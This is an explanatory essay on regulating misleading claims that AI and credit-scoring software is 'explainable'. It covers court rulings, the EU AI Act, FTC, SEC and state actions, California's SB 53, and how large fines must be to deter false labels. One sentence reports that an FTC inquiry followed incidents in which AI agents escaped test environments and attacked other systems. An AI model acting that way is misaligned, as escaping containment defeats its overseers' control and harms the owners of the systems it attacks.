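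Courts have begun to rule on how companies explain automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet later supplied suggested that the customer's credit was particularly good. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

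The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have altered the result, which is close to the postcode test. If a company objects that the answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data-protection authority, which then decides what the person may see.

American lenders have a similar duty. When they refuse credit, federal rules require them to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they actually considered. A bank that gives "short credit history" as the reason when the postcode drove the decision may be breaking the law, even if its vendor's software generated the explanation. Because the duty falls on the bank, it has a strong incentive to make the vendor guarantee the stated reasons and pay if they are false.

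From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will place duties on the vendor too. Systems that score people's credit will have to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret their output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies it is whichever is lower, so a small vendor with sales of €20 million would risk up to €600,000.

### Investigations and new law in 2026

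The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer, after incidents in which the companies' AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other systems. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the demands cover security incidents and safeguards, and also ask for marketing materials.

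The request for marketing materials could matter for transparency claims because investigators who have both the advertisements and the internal records can catch specific false statements, which the transparency index would miss. The FTC has not accused either company of making a false claim about transparency, and the inquiry may end without a case.

Several states sued OpenAI on the same day under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes how state authorities have also pursued companies that sell products as substitutes for doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. These laws already cover false statements of all kinds, so a state could sue over false explanations without new legislation.

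The SEC is looking at what AI companies tell investors. Its head of enforcement, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency's main concern was accurate disclosure of "material information", meaning facts that matter to an investment decision. EconoTimes notes that the report of his remarks named no company under examination. A false claim of explainability would interest the SEC only if it mattered to investors, which is more likely for a start-up with a single product than for a company with hundreds.

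California has gone further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks those models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers must also publish their safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. Such statements are illegal even if nobody bought anything because of them, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. SB 53 does not cover loan software, and it covers claims that a model is explainable only if they bear on catastrophic risk.

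### How large the fine has to be

In the earlier example of the honesty condition, a fine of €500,000 was just enough when the chance of catching a false claim was 10%. If the chance falls to 5%, the fine must rise to €1.1 million. It has to more than double because a vendor that is caught also loses the €100,000 that the label brings in, and that amount stays the same.

| Chance of catching a false claim | Fine that makes honesty the better choice | Fine that deters a vendor who cannot meet the criteria |
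|---|---|---|
| 20% | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| 10% | €500,000 | €900,000 |
| 5% | €1.1 million | €1.9 million |
| 1% | €5.9 million | €9.9 million |

With a fine the size of Delphia's, treating dollars as euros, the detection rate would have to be 18% to keep a capable vendor honest and 31% to deter one that cannot meet the criteria. With no fine, as for Workado and Pieces, the rates are 60% and 100%. The British maximum fine, 10% of turnover, would be €2 million for a vendor with sales of €20 million, and the rates would then need to be only 3% and 5%. However, the CMA's new power doesn't cover sales to banks.

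The business scholar Suvrat Dhanorkar argues in Katie Couric Media's *Companies Are Hyping AI the Same Way They Talked Up Sustainability* that AI washing will continue as long as its expected gains exceed its expected penalties. The gains can be very large when companies address investors. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by about 600% after it announced a vague plan in April 2026 to move into AI. Nobody has shown that the announcement was false, but the jump suggests that a fine of $225,000 might be small compared with the gains from a well-timed exaggeration.

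Dhanorkar's best example of a penalty that changed behaviour is Volkswagen's, which totalled more than $30 billion in fines, settlements and other costs. The company had sold "clean" diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment attached, which they could do without Volkswagen's permission. A vendor that runs loan software on its own servers can refuse to let outsiders test it in a similar way, so it would have less reason to fear a fine on that scale.

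Catching a false claim also does little if nobody acts on it. The labelling scheme designed for the banks would catch about 18% of false claims in a year. If the scheme could only withdraw the label and had to leave the €500,000 fine to a regulator, the regulator would have to act on 47% of the cases to keep capable vendors honest, and 91% to deter those that cannot meet the criteria. Neither figure is realistic, because the CMA has opened only 20 consumer investigations in 18 months for the whole British economy. The banks would do better to write the penalty into the contract that every vendor signs when it applies, although a court might reduce a sum that looked out of proportion to the harm.

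### Words too vague to prove false

A vendor accused of lying about an "interpretable" product can defend itself by choosing a definition of the word that the product meets. Hodge quotes the lawyer Tim Rosenberger, who thinks most corporate claims about AI "have enough of a basis in fact to evade regulation". If he is right, higher fines would change little, because the authorities would seldom win a case.

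Under American law, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC can win by showing that the company had no good evidence, without proving the claim false. This works well for a claim like "98% accurate". For "explainable", the FTC would first have to persuade a judge that buyers understand the word as a factual promise, and show what they think it promises.

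A better remedy would be a law modelled on the EU's treatment of "green". It could forbid vendors to call a product "explainable" unless they state on the same page what the software explains and how well it did in a test. For example, a vendor might write that its software lists every input that lowered an applicant's score by 10 points or more, with 14 omissions in a test of 3,000 refusals. If an assessor repeats the test and finds 200 omissions, the vendor cannot defend itself by choosing another definition of "explainable".

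It is too early to copy the other part of the EU rule, which lets holders of a recognised label use generic words. No AI certificate has a standing comparable to the EU Ecolabel's, and the public criteria of the leading schemes do not require testing whether explanations are faithful. Recognising one of these schemes now would give its certificate holders a legal right to use such words without making their explanations any more accurate.

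Before the EU directive passed, D'Hollander and Giannini, of the sustainability standards organisation ISEAL, doubted that banning particular terms would work and wanted authorities to judge each claim on its merits. Vendors could replace a banned word with a new one, such as "glass-box", and the EU tries to prevent this by also covering statements similar to its listed examples. Judging every claim separately would be fairer to a company with an unusual but honest product. It would also take regulators far more time, so they could pursue fewer false claims.

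The Texas settlement is a compromise between the two approaches. Pieces may advertise any measure if it defines the measure and explains the calculation. If every vendor had to do the same, the bank's specialists could see whether two "explainability scores" measured the same thing. The requirement would not help with a brochure that used the word "explainability" but gave no score.

### Companies that stop talking

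Heavier penalties may also lead companies to say less. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts this for firms that know little about their own record, and D'Hollander and Giannini warned that overly strict rules could reduce the information available to buyers. The harm depends on which companies say less. Buyers lose nothing when a vendor that never tested its explanations drops the word "explainable", but they lose useful information when a vendor that found 14 omissions in a test of 3,000 refusals keeps the result secret because its lawyers fear a dispute over any the test missed.

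One remedy is to require disclosure, so that companies that publish nothing also break the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids them to lie about following it. Such a requirement achieves little if nobody checks who has failed to publish, as New York City's hiring law shows.

Lawmakers can also protect companies that make honest mistakes. SB 53 exempts a developer's statements about catastrophic risk if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A similar exemption for AI labels could tempt vendors to avoid testing, because a vendor that never looks for omissions can sincerely believe there are none. The exemption should therefore cover only vendors that ran the required test, published the result and corrected any fault promptly.

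In the example, an honest vendor faces a 5% chance that an assessor wrongly fails its product. The risk of losing the label and paying the fine costs it €30,000 on average, out of a profit of €40,000. If such an exemption removes the fine but the vendor still loses the label, the average cost falls to €5,000. A cheating vendor would still face the full fine, so the exemption would not make cheating more attractive.
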